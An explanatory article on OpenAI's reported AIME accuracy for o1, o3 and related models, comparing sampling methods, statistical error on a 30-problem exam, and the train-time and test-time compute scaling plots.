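# OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the AIME: reported accuracy and the compute scaling curves

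## The exam, the models and the ways of counting a correct answer

OpenAI's o1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's announcement in September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with about 10% for the company's older model GPT-4o. The announcement also included two plots of o1's accuracy on the exam, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering. In both, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor.

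### The AIME

The AIME is the middle stage of a contest that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for school students. Students qualify through one of two easier papers, the AMC 10 and the AMC 12. Under its *AMC Policies*, the MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12. They have three hours to solve 15 problems without a calculator. The MAA sets two AIME papers a year, AIME I for the main date and AIME II for students who cannot attend it. A student who sits both faces disqualification, according to the MAA's *Information Overview*. Language models can take both, so "the 2024 AIME" as an AI benchmark usually means the two papers together, with 30 problems.

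The exam exists to pick entrants for the USA Mathematical Olympiad and its junior counterpart, which between them take about 500 students a year. In 2024 the MAA ranked candidates for the senior Olympiad by an index: the AMC 12 score plus ten times the AIME score. A perfect AIME was therefore worth 150 points, but no AIME score settled the matter by itself. (The MAA has since doubled the AIME's weight.)

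Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes the exam convenient for testing software because a program can mark it by comparing two numbers and a blind guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025), which tested language models on the exam, counted a fraction, an out-of-range number or a missing answer as wrong. Under this kind of marking, a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earns the same mark as a sound solution. The Olympiad itself can't be marked this way, because its six problems call for written proofs.

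### The models and their training

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and published scores for the unfinished o1 the same day. The full o1 followed in December. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records that OpenAI opened applications to test a successor, o3, on 20 December. The smaller and cheaper o3-mini came out in January 2025, and o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. All except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. They are old by the standards of late 2026. The *o1-preview* page in the research group Epoch AI's index of models lists a best score of 100% on a mock AIME, compared with 31% for o1-preview.

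OpenAI has described this training only in outline. Users of o1 also could not read its chain of thought, so *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an outside study of o1-preview, had to rely on a count of the hidden tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for training of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its training program gives the model a question and collects 16 attempts. A simple rule checks each final answer and gives one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the required format. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the model so that attempts with positive values become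 more likely and the others less likely. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, provides no signal on correctness, because no attempt differs from the average.

Nobody grades the intermediate steps. DeepSeek's model still wrote longer chains of thought as training went on, checking its work more and changing its approach more often, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI reports similar behavior in o1, but whether it used a similar algorithm is not public.

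OpenAI's announcement of o1 distinguishes train-time compute from test-time compute. Train-time compute is the computation used for reinforcement learning, excluding the earlier training on text. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation used to answer a question. It grows if the model thinks for longer in a single attempt, or if it makes many attempts and some procedure picks one of them. Raising accuracy in either way is called inference scaling.

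### Pass@1, consensus and re-ranking

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. There are several ways to score such varying results, and OpenAI used three of them for o1.

Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves with one attempt at each, usually averaged over many runs. A problem that the model solves in 40% of its attempts then contributes 0.4 to the total. For consensus, or cons@k, the model attempts each problem k times and only its most common answer is graded; OpenAI used 64 attempts. Re-ranking also starts from many attempts, 1,000 in OpenAI's case, but a learned scoring function rates them and only the highest-rated answer is graded. Consensus thus uses about 64 times as much computation as a single attempt, and re-ranking at least 1,000 times as much. Headline scores do not always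 come with the method used. OpenAI's product announcement of the same day (2024) gave the new model's score as 83% without naming a method; the figure matches the consensus score with 64 attempts.

How much voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the rest are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, at 5% each. Among 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about three. Chance usually shifts these counts by only a few votes, so the vote picks a wrong answer less than once in ten thousand tries.

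Voting can lower accuracy on a problem that invites a common mistake. If about 30% of attempts are right but 50% make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, that answer gets about 32 votes and the right one about 19. The vote is then right only about 3% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and with 1,000 votes it would almost never be right. Averaged over the two problems, voting still raises the score from 35% to just over 50%.

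*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the model produces the right answer more often, and to 0 if it produces it less often. With unlimited votes, consensus accuracy is therefore the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

Re-ranking works under a looser condition than voting. As *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out, a procedure that can recognise a correct solution benefits from even a small chance of producing one. If only 1% of attempts are right, a vote will very likely fail, but a batch of 1,000 attempts will contain about ten right answers and almost certainly at least one. The result then depends on the scoring function. A bigger batch also contains more wrong answers that happen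 to score highly, and Komiyama and colleagues list the low risk of this problem among the advantages of voting. OpenAI's post calls its scoring function "learned" and does not describe it further.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Both of OpenAI's plots have pass@1 accuracy on an ordinary vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal one. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps to the right multiply the cost by equal factors. The marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 stand the same distance apart, and each of those steps is an order of magnitude. A straight line on such a plot has the equation

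accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the gain in percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

An imaginary model with b = 10 that scores 40% with one unit of compute per question would reach 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. The step from 40% to 50% takes nine extra units, and the step from 60% to 70% takes 900. Doubling the compute adds about three points anywhere on the line. The line looks steady on a logarithmic plot, but the gain from each extra unit of compute shrinks steeply. The line must eventually bend because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

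### How finely 30 problems can measure

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. Komiyama and colleagues, for example, found that combining a strong model's votes with a weaker model's raised the strong model's score on the 2025 AIME by one problem, from 90.0% to 93.3%, in the limit of unlimited votes.

A score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, so the score is only an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For n questions, a single run and an accuracy of p, the standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 74% on 30 problems this is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. It shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, to about 4 points at 95%. The 95% interval around a score of 74%, 1.96 standard errors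 to each side, runs from about 58% to 90%. This interval is itself rough because it relies on a normal approximation, for which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls for more than 100 questions.

Running the test many times and averaging removes some of this error, but only some. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts, so that with K attempts per problem

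variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance between attempts / K) / n.

The variance between attempts comes from the model's inconsistency on a given problem, and averaging over more attempts brings it towards zero. The variance between problems arises because some are harder for the model than others and another year's paper would have had a different mix, so repeating the same problems does not reduce it.

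If a model had a 74% chance of solving each problem, its whole 8-point standard error would come from inconsistency, and averaging enough runs would remove it. If it instead always solved the same 22 problems and never solved the other eight, it would score 73% on every run, and the uncertainty about its wider ability would be as large after a thousand runs as after one. Real models fall between these extremes. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, two thirds of the variance comes from inconsistency. On 30 problems, that would mean a standard error of 9.1 points for one run and 5.4 points for an average of 64 runs.

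In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran nine small open models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds each (a seed fixes the model's random choices) and otherwise identical settings. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the AIME among the worst cases. A standard deviation of 15 points is hard to believe for the AIME, because independent attempts at 30 problems should give at most 9.1 points, the value for a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their ten-seed results are more in line with theory. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller of two DeepSeek models averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the larger averaged 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

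These numbers allow a rough division of the error between seeds and the choice of problems. At the smaller model's score of 28.7%, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run. Seeds account for 4.8 points and, because the two parts add as squares, the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7. For the larger model, the two parts are 6.3 and 6.6. Averaging ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would cut the smaller model's seed error from 4.8 points to 1.5 but would not reduce the 6.7 points from the choice of problems. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster also shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points, even in averages over several seeds, and a tight limit on answer length lowered scores because it cut the reasoning short.

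Anyone who cares only about these 30 problems can ignore the variance between problems, as Wang notes. Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of this variance, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. That reduction is lost when the models are compared across years. If one model scored 74% in a single run on the 2024 papers and another scored 74% in a single run on the 2025 papers, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 11 points.

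## The accuracy figures OpenAI published, and which of them can be compared

OpenAI published AIME scores for o1, o3 and related smaller models at least nine times between September 2024 and August 2025. The scores differ in model version, exam year, the number of attempts used to produce each answer, and whether the model could run code. The table lists the main ones in order of publication. "High" and "medium" are reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model reasons.

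| Model | Published | Exam | Sampling | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sep 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 / cons@64 | none | 9.3% / 13.4% |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 / cons@64 | none | 44.6% / 56.7% |
| o1 (unfinished) | Sep 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 / cons@64 | none | 74.4% / 83.3% |
| o1 (unfinished) | Sep 2024 | 2024 | re-ranking of 1,000 | none | 93% |
| o1 | early Dec 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 / four out of four | none | 78% / 67% |
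| o1 pro mode | early Dec 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 / four out of four | none | 86% / 80% |
| o1 (developers' version) | 17 Dec 2024 | 2024 | pass@1 | none | 79.2% |
| o3 (preview) | 20 Dec 2024 | 2024 | not stated | not stated | 96.7% |
| o3-mini, high | Jan 2025 | 2024 | not stated | none | 83.6% |
| o3-mini, high | Feb and Apr 2025 | 2024 | not stated | none | 87.3% |
| o1, high | Apr 2025 | 2024 | not stated | none | 74.3% |
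| o3, high | Apr 2025 | 2024 | pass@1 | none | 91.6% |
| o4-mini, high | Apr 2025 | 2024 | pass@1 | none | 93.4% |
| o3, high | Apr 2025 | 2025 | pass@1 | none | 88.9% |
| o4-mini, high | Apr 2025 | 2025 | pass@1 | none | 92.7% |
| o3, high | Apr 2025 | 2025 | pass@1 / cons@8 | Python | 98.4% / 100% |
| o4-mini, high | Apr 2025 | 2025 | pass@1 / cons@8 | Python | 99.5% / 100% |
| o3, medium | Jun 2025 | 2024 | pass@1 | not stated | 90% |
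| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 2024 | pass@1 | not stated | 93% |
| o3 | Aug 2025 | 2024 | not stated | yes | 95.2% |
| o4-mini | Aug 2025 | 2024 | not stated | yes | 98.7% |

### The scores of September 2024

The September figures are the easiest to compare, because OpenAI scored three models on the same exam in the same two ways. o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points with one attempt per problem and by 70 with a vote over 64 attempts. Comparing o1's vote with GPT-4o's single attempts gives a gap of 74 points, which overstates the difference between the models. Voting also did not make up for the difference between o1-preview and o1, since o1-preview with 64 attempts per problem scored 18 points below o1 with one.

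OpenAI published no re-ranked score for GPT-4o or o1-preview, so o1's 93% can't be used to compare the models. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute unless it specified otherwise. The model available to the public that day was o1-preview, which scored 44.6% with a single attempt per problem.

In the text of the announcement, OpenAI put GPT-4o at 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, but the two entries in its table work out to 1.4 and 2.0 problems. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. Seven months later, a table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* listed the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 13.1%. These differences are small next to o1's lead, but they show that OpenAI's figures for one model can vary by several points from one table to another.

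### Whether 13.9 out of 15 clears the Olympiad cutoff

OpenAI wrote that the re-ranked score, an average of 13.9 out of 15, put o1 among the top 500 students in the country and "above the cutoff" for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Students who reach the AIME through the AMC 12 don't face a cutoff on the AIME alone. The MAA uses an index that adds their AMC 12 score to ten times their AIME score, so 13.9 would contribute 139 points.

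The MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) confirms the same formula for the following year. Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* lists the 2025 thresholds, which ranged from 237 to 251.5 depending on which papers a student took. An entrant with 139 points from the AIME would have needed between 98 and 112.5 out of 150 on the AMC 12, and one with a perfect AIME score would still have needed at least 87.

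o1 would probably have found them, since the AMC 12 is the easier paper, but OpenAI's announcement included no AMC 12 score. The claim is therefore plausible and unproven. It also depends heavily on the re-ranking. With its single-attempt average of 11.1, o1 would have needed 126 to 140.5 on the AMC 12.

A small group of students does qualify on the AIME alone, but according to the USA Mathematical Talent Search, they must first score at least 68 out of 75 in that separate contest. OpenAI did not enter o1 by that route either. A human candidate also submits only one paper, rather than the best-rated of 1,000 attempts at each problem.

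### The released o1 and o1 pro mode

OpenAI released the full o1 in early December 2024 together with o1 pro mode, which uses more compute on each question and came with a $200 monthly plan. OpenAI charted the accuracy of both on the 2024 AIME. *Higher Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the single-attempt scores as 78% for o1 and 86% for pro mode.

OpenAI added a stricter test that credits a model with solving a problem only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. On that test o1 fell to 67% and pro mode to 80%, so pro mode's lead widened from 8 points to 13. OpenAI presented this improved reliability as pro mode's main strength.

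If o1 had had a 78% chance of solving each problem, it would have passed the four-attempt test on only 37% of them (0.78⁴), but it passed on 67%. Most of its score therefore came from problems it solved nearly every time, and chance mattered only for a smaller group that it solved some of the time.

o1 pro mode's 86% may not be a single-attempt score in the same sense as o1's 78%. OpenAI has not disclosed pro mode's method, but *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, cites a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pro mode runs several responses in parallel and returns the most common answer. If that is right, each pro mode "attempt" is a vote among several responses, and its score is better compared with o1's consensus score of 83.3% from September.

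On 17 December OpenAI (2024) released a further version of o1 for developers and reported 79.2% at pass@1. The same table listed o1-preview at 42.0%, compared with 44.6% in September. By April 2025 OpenAI was listing o1 at high effort with 74.3%, almost the same as the unfinished model's score. The four figures for o1 therefore range from 74.3% to 79.2%, a spread of about one and a half problems. OpenAI published neither error bars nor the number of runs with these scores, so a reader can't tell how much of the spread comes from changes to the model rather than chance. From these figures, o1's accuracy can't be stated much more exactly than the middle or high seventies.

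### The basis of o3's 96.7%

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. In *Live blog* (Willison, 2024), the software developer Simon Willison reported the scores on the AIME chart as 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. According to a machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, compared o3's 96.7% with o1's 83.3% and said that o3 "often just misses one question". He did not mention how many attempts the score was based on.

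The two older models' figures are the consensus scores from September, not the single-attempt ones. The neighboring chart, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, also uses consensus scores for these models. Willison recorded 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1 there, matching the September consensus scores; their single-attempt scores were 73.3% and 77.3%. Putting a single-attempt score for o3 next to consensus scores would have been odd and unflattering to the new model.

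The 96.7% score equals 29 problems out of 30, which is some further evidence for consensus voting. Grading one answer per problem, as in a single round of voting, always gives a whole number of correct problems, whereas averaging over many single attempts usually does not (o1's 74.4% is 22.3 problems). But a single run through the exam would also give a whole number, so the score doesn't prove that voting was used. Chen's remark is consistent with either method.

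OpenAI did use many attempts for other o3 results that day. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested the preview at OpenAI's direction with 6 and with 1,024 samples per task. In Interconnects, Lambert takes o3's competitive programming result to be a consensus score as well, with an undisclosed number of votes. He adds that readers often missed that the solid bars in OpenAI's charts showed single attempts and the shaded extensions showed consensus scores. Later in the livestream, the researcher Hongyu Ren pointed out that the solid bars in o3-mini's AIME results were pass@1, but nobody said the same about o3.

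The 96.7% is probably a consensus score, but OpenAI did not state the method in the livestream or in its launch post for the released o3 four months later. A single-attempt score that high was possible, since o4-mini reached 93.4% in April. The safest comparison is the one Chen made, with o1's 83.3%, which gives a gain of four problems. Comparing 96.7% with o1's single-attempt 74.4% would give a gain of nearly seven, but some of that would probably come from voting.

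### The preview and the released o3

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 scored 91.6% on the same exam with one attempt per problem and no tools. The 96.7% score came from a different model, so the five-point difference does not isolate the effect of voting.

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 is a different model from the preview. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for chat and product use, given it the ability to read images, and offered users less test-time compute than the preview had used. A fall in the AIME score could come from any of these changes or from the sampling method, and no published experiment separates their effects.

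The gap was much larger on ARC Prize's own puzzles. The preview scored 76% and 88% at its two compute levels, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Part of that gap may come from a training difference that doesn't apply to the AIME. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but did not train the released model directly on them.

OpenAI's later products did not immediately close the gap on the 2024 AIME. In June 2025 it released o3-pro, which spends more compute per question than o3. *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports OpenAI's first-try scores as 93% for o3-pro, 90% for o3 at medium effort and 86% for o1-pro. These three scores come from one set of tests, so they can be compared with each other. The released o3 seems to have gained little on this exam from thinking longer, since its scores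 of 90% at medium effort and 91.6% at high effort differ by about half a problem.

### Two scores for o3-mini

o3-mini came with three effort settings, so one model could produce quite different AIME scores. At its launch in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its performance on the 2024 exam as comparable to o1-mini's at low effort and to o1's at medium effort, and as better than both at high effort.

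OpenAI published two figures for the high setting. The text description of the chart on its launch page lists 83.6%, but from the following month OpenAI used 87.3%. The later figure appears in the comparison published with GPT-4.5, which Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* reproduces, and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 table.

The 87.3% is probably a single-attempt score, like the 83.6%, and not a consensus score. The GPT-4.1 table lists it in the same row as 74.3% for o1, which is far below o1's consensus score and close to its September pass@1. Neither 83.6% nor 87.3% is a whole number of problems out of 30, so both look like averages over repeated runs. The conflict more likely comes from evaluations of two slightly different versions, or from a description written for an earlier draft of the chart, though OpenAI has not addressed it. The later 87.3% is the better figure for comparisons with o3 and o4-mini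 because OpenAI kept using it. The two figures differ by about one problem.

### o3 and o4-mini with and without Python

For its o3 and o4-mini launch charts, OpenAI (2025) ran every model at high effort. Without tools, the smaller o4-mini scored slightly higher than o3 on both exams, with 93.4% against 91.6% on AIME 2024 and 92.7% against 88.9% on AIME 2025. Each lead amounts to about one problem or less, so they are weak evidence that o4-mini is better at mathematics in general. The gain from o1's 74.3% to o3's 91.6% on the 2024 exam is about five problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

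OpenAI also let o3 and o4-mini write and run Python programs on the 2025 exam. With one attempt per problem, o3 scored 98.4% and o4-mini scored 99.5%. With a vote over eight attempts, both scored 100%. The average number of problems o4-mini missed in a single attempt at the exam, out of 30, fell from about two without Python to less than 0.2 with it.

Part of the reason is that AIME problems often ask how many numbers, paths or arrangements satisfy some condition. A student has to find an argument that makes the count manageable by hand, but a program can often try all the cases. Writing a correct program for a hard problem also takes skill, though a different skill from solving it on paper. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the AIME and warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools. It presented the results as an example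 of how well o4-mini uses its tools.

In a later chart, headed "With Tools", OpenAI gave o3 95.2% and o4-mini 98.7% on the 2024 exam and repeated the two Python scores for 2025. The chart also includes o3-mini, marked with an asterisk, at 87.3% for 2024 and 86.5% for 2025. The asterisk evidently means that o3-mini worked without tools, since 87.3% matches its earlier score without them. Readers who miss the asterisk will credit the newer models with an improvement that comes partly from Python.

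### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, a comparison of scores obtained by different sampling methods led to a public dispute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that month's AIME, on which Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini appeared to beat OpenAI's best available model. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% and Grok 3 mini 90.8%, both by a vote over 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing these scores with one of 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort, which involved no vote. The o3-mini score came from MathArena, an independent site that tests models on recent contests.

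With one attempt per problem, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%. Grok 3 leads o3-mini by about 7 points when only Grok 3's score uses majority voting, but trails it by about 9 when both are scored on single attempts. Igor Babushkin of xAI answered that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons of its own. OpenAI's charts had mostly compared its own models with each other, but he was right about the labelling, since the December livestream showed bars without explaining them. An independent researcher later redrew the comparison with nearly every model at cons@64.

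### AIME scores in 2026

Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, has stopped testing new models on the AIME because scores have saturated. The final ranking in Vals AI's *AIME*, dated 16 April 2026, has Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 98.13%, followed by Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both with 96.88%. The gap between first and second is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

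Scores on the newest exams are just as high. LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists 35 models on its *AIME 2026* page, with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%. The site has no record of who ran the test behind the top score or what setup they used.

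## OpenAI's scaling plots and what was inferred from them

OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes two plots, with train-time compute on the left and test-time compute on the right. In each, the points lie close to a straight line. The horizontal axes have no numbers, so a reader can't work out how many tokens, chips or dollars each point required.

OpenAI did not explain how it varied the thinking time for the right-hand plot. It may have trained o1 to follow an effort setting, or it may have cut the chain of thought off at a limit. A model that is cut off often gives no answer, which would lower the scores at the left end of the plot and make the line steeper. OpenAI also did not say whether it held o1's thinking time fixed in the tests for the training plot. If it did not, and reinforcement learning lengthened o1's chains of thought as it did those of DeepSeek's model, part of the gain in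 that plot comes from longer thinking. OpenAI's later paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same two trends for competition mathematics but does not settle either point.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found from the plots that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range of compute. His revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces a later copy of the plots in which OpenAI put relative numbers on the axes, and those numbers confirm the range.

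Ord reads the highest point on the test-time plot as roughly 80%. That is higher than the 74.4% in OpenAI's table of results, even though OpenAI tested o1 at maximum test-time compute by default. The difference is less than two problems out of 30. The top point may come from a different version of the model, a longer thinking time than the standard maximum, or a lucky run, and OpenAI has not said which. The training plot ends lower, at about 66%. If both plots describe the same finished model, OpenAI must have tested it for the training plot with about a third of the test-time compute it used for the highest point on the test-time plot.

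### The longer training curve of April 2025

OpenAI showed another training curve in its o3 release livestream. Ord reads it as covering three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3, with accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88%. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

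The presenters did not explain what the horizontal axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The first version of o1 on the plot used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored around 25%, but a model with so little total training would probably do very badly on the AIME. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 that had barely begun to learn from text, which would make little sense. On Epoch AI's reading, reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 but was then only a small part of total training compute.

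### How steep the lines are

A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The April curve rises 15.5 points per tenfold increase, over a range a hundred times as wide.

Since the lines must bend before they reach 100%, Ord presumes that the plotted points lie on the middle part of an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steepest halfway up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits such a curve to training results, though *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line fit about equally well on the 2024 AIME. On an S-curve, the same underlying improvement raises accuracy by fewer percentage points near the top or bottom than in the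 middle, so comparing slopes in percentage points could mislead.

Log-odds correct for this. If p is the model's accuracy, its odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If accuracy follows a logistic curve (a standard S-shape) with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. For the test-time plot, that amount is

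[ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.20/0.80)] / 2 = 1.39.

| Plot | Rise in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time, Sep 2024 | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| Training, Sep 2024 | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| Training, Apr 2025 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 |

On either measure, the test-time line is 1.8 to 2 times as steep as the training lines. From this, Ord derives the rule of thumb that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The factor in the table ranges from about 4,000 to 11,000, depending on the training curve and the measure.

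Small errors in reading the plots can change the factor a lot, because it depends exponentially on the slope. If the September training line really ran from 30% to 69%, only three points further at each end, its slope would be 19.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the factor would fall to about 1,200. It seems safe to say that training gains require more orders of magnitude of compute than test-time gains, but the figure of 10,000 is much less certain.

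The slopes also don't show whether training or test-time compute is more cost-effective, because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for test-time compute on every question.

### Longer thinking compared with voting

Test-time compute can also be used for more attempts at each problem. In OpenAI's September scores, a vote over 64 attempts raised o1's accuracy from 74.4% to 83.3%. Since 64 attempts take 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than one, voting added about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with roughly 30 for longer thinking.

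Voting started from a higher accuracy, which left fewer points to gain, but it also improved accuracy less than thinking did when measured in log-odds, by 0.30 per tenfold increase in compute compared with 1.39. The o1-preview result is less affected by the ceiling because its single-attempt score of 44.6% was near the middle of the scale. Voting raised that score to 56.7%, a gain of 6.7 points, or 0.27 in log-odds, per tenfold increase. Re-ranking 1,000 attempts gave o1 a larger log-odds gain of 0.51 per tenfold increase, still far below the slope of the test-time plot.

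OpenAI did not publish results for more compute than the plot shows. If o1 had already reached the length at which more thinking stops helping, more compute could improve accuracy only through extra attempts, and the gains would be as slow as the shallow voting slope indicates.

### A new way to scale, at an exponential price

Some of o1's developers considered the plots more important than the scores. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that people had worried that AI would plateau because training on text was becoming so expensive. o1 offered a second dimension to scale, which developers had barely used, and he took this to mean that "the ceiling is a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". He also accepted that longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

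*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) notes that o1's accuracy rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute, and infers that the most capable models will be very expensive to run at first. A developer that had just built a human-level system could then not immediately run hundreds of millions of copies of it, which would remove one way AI might overpower people. A commenter replied that extra search raises scores at once but the gains soon level off, and that its main value is in producing training data, so much of the money spent on long answers is really spent on training. When o1 finds a correct answer after a long search, the developer can delete the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution, so that it needs less search for the same problem.

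ARC Prize concluded that once a model can use a variable amount of compute on a question, a benchmark score means little unless the amount used is known. OpenAI had fixed one point on the compute curve for o1's users and did not disclose the details.

Ord first responded in January 2025 in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought. He pointed out that readers are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the one for Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential progress. OpenAI's plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. He called this the usual sign of brute force, though he added that refined methods sometimes require exponentially more compute too.

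He compared the plots with experiments in which other researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Those results also form a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. A model could produce such a line if it solved one group of problems on nearly every attempt, a second group of the same size about one time in ten, a third one time in a hundred, and a fourth one time in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then let it solve roughly one more group, so accuracy would climb by equal steps with no improvement in the reasoning.

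Ord therefore concluded that the plots could not show whether o1 did better than repeated sampling. He guessed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI would probably not have needed so long to develop it. To find out, he wanted developers to plot their models against repeated sampling and human performance over the same range of compute. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would be real progress.

He was right about the plots taken alone. OpenAI's voting scores provide part of the missing comparison, and they show a large advantage for longer thinking. They don't cover the most generous form of repeated sampling, in which a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, because OpenAI never published a score of that kind for o1.

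### Whether cheap gains from training were running out

In October 2025 Ord turned to the training plot and considered the cost of further scaling. If reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of o1's earlier training on text, multiplying it by ten for o3 would raise that addition to 10% and the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November revision he allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

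He also estimated how much more compute reinforcement learning would need to deliver an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such advance had taken about 100 times more compute for training on text. Two earlier studies had estimated that the equivalent increase in test-time compute was about 1,000 times, or three orders of magnitude. By his reading of the slopes, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude, which makes six, or a factor of a million. No company could afford that increase once reinforcement learning made up a large part of the total cost. He concluded that further progress from scaling compute would have to come mostly from longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

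As a check, Ord compared OpenAI's models at different answer lengths. o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as expected if accuracy rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with answer length. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks. These results support the rule only loosely, because the newer models may also have had better data or a better starting model.

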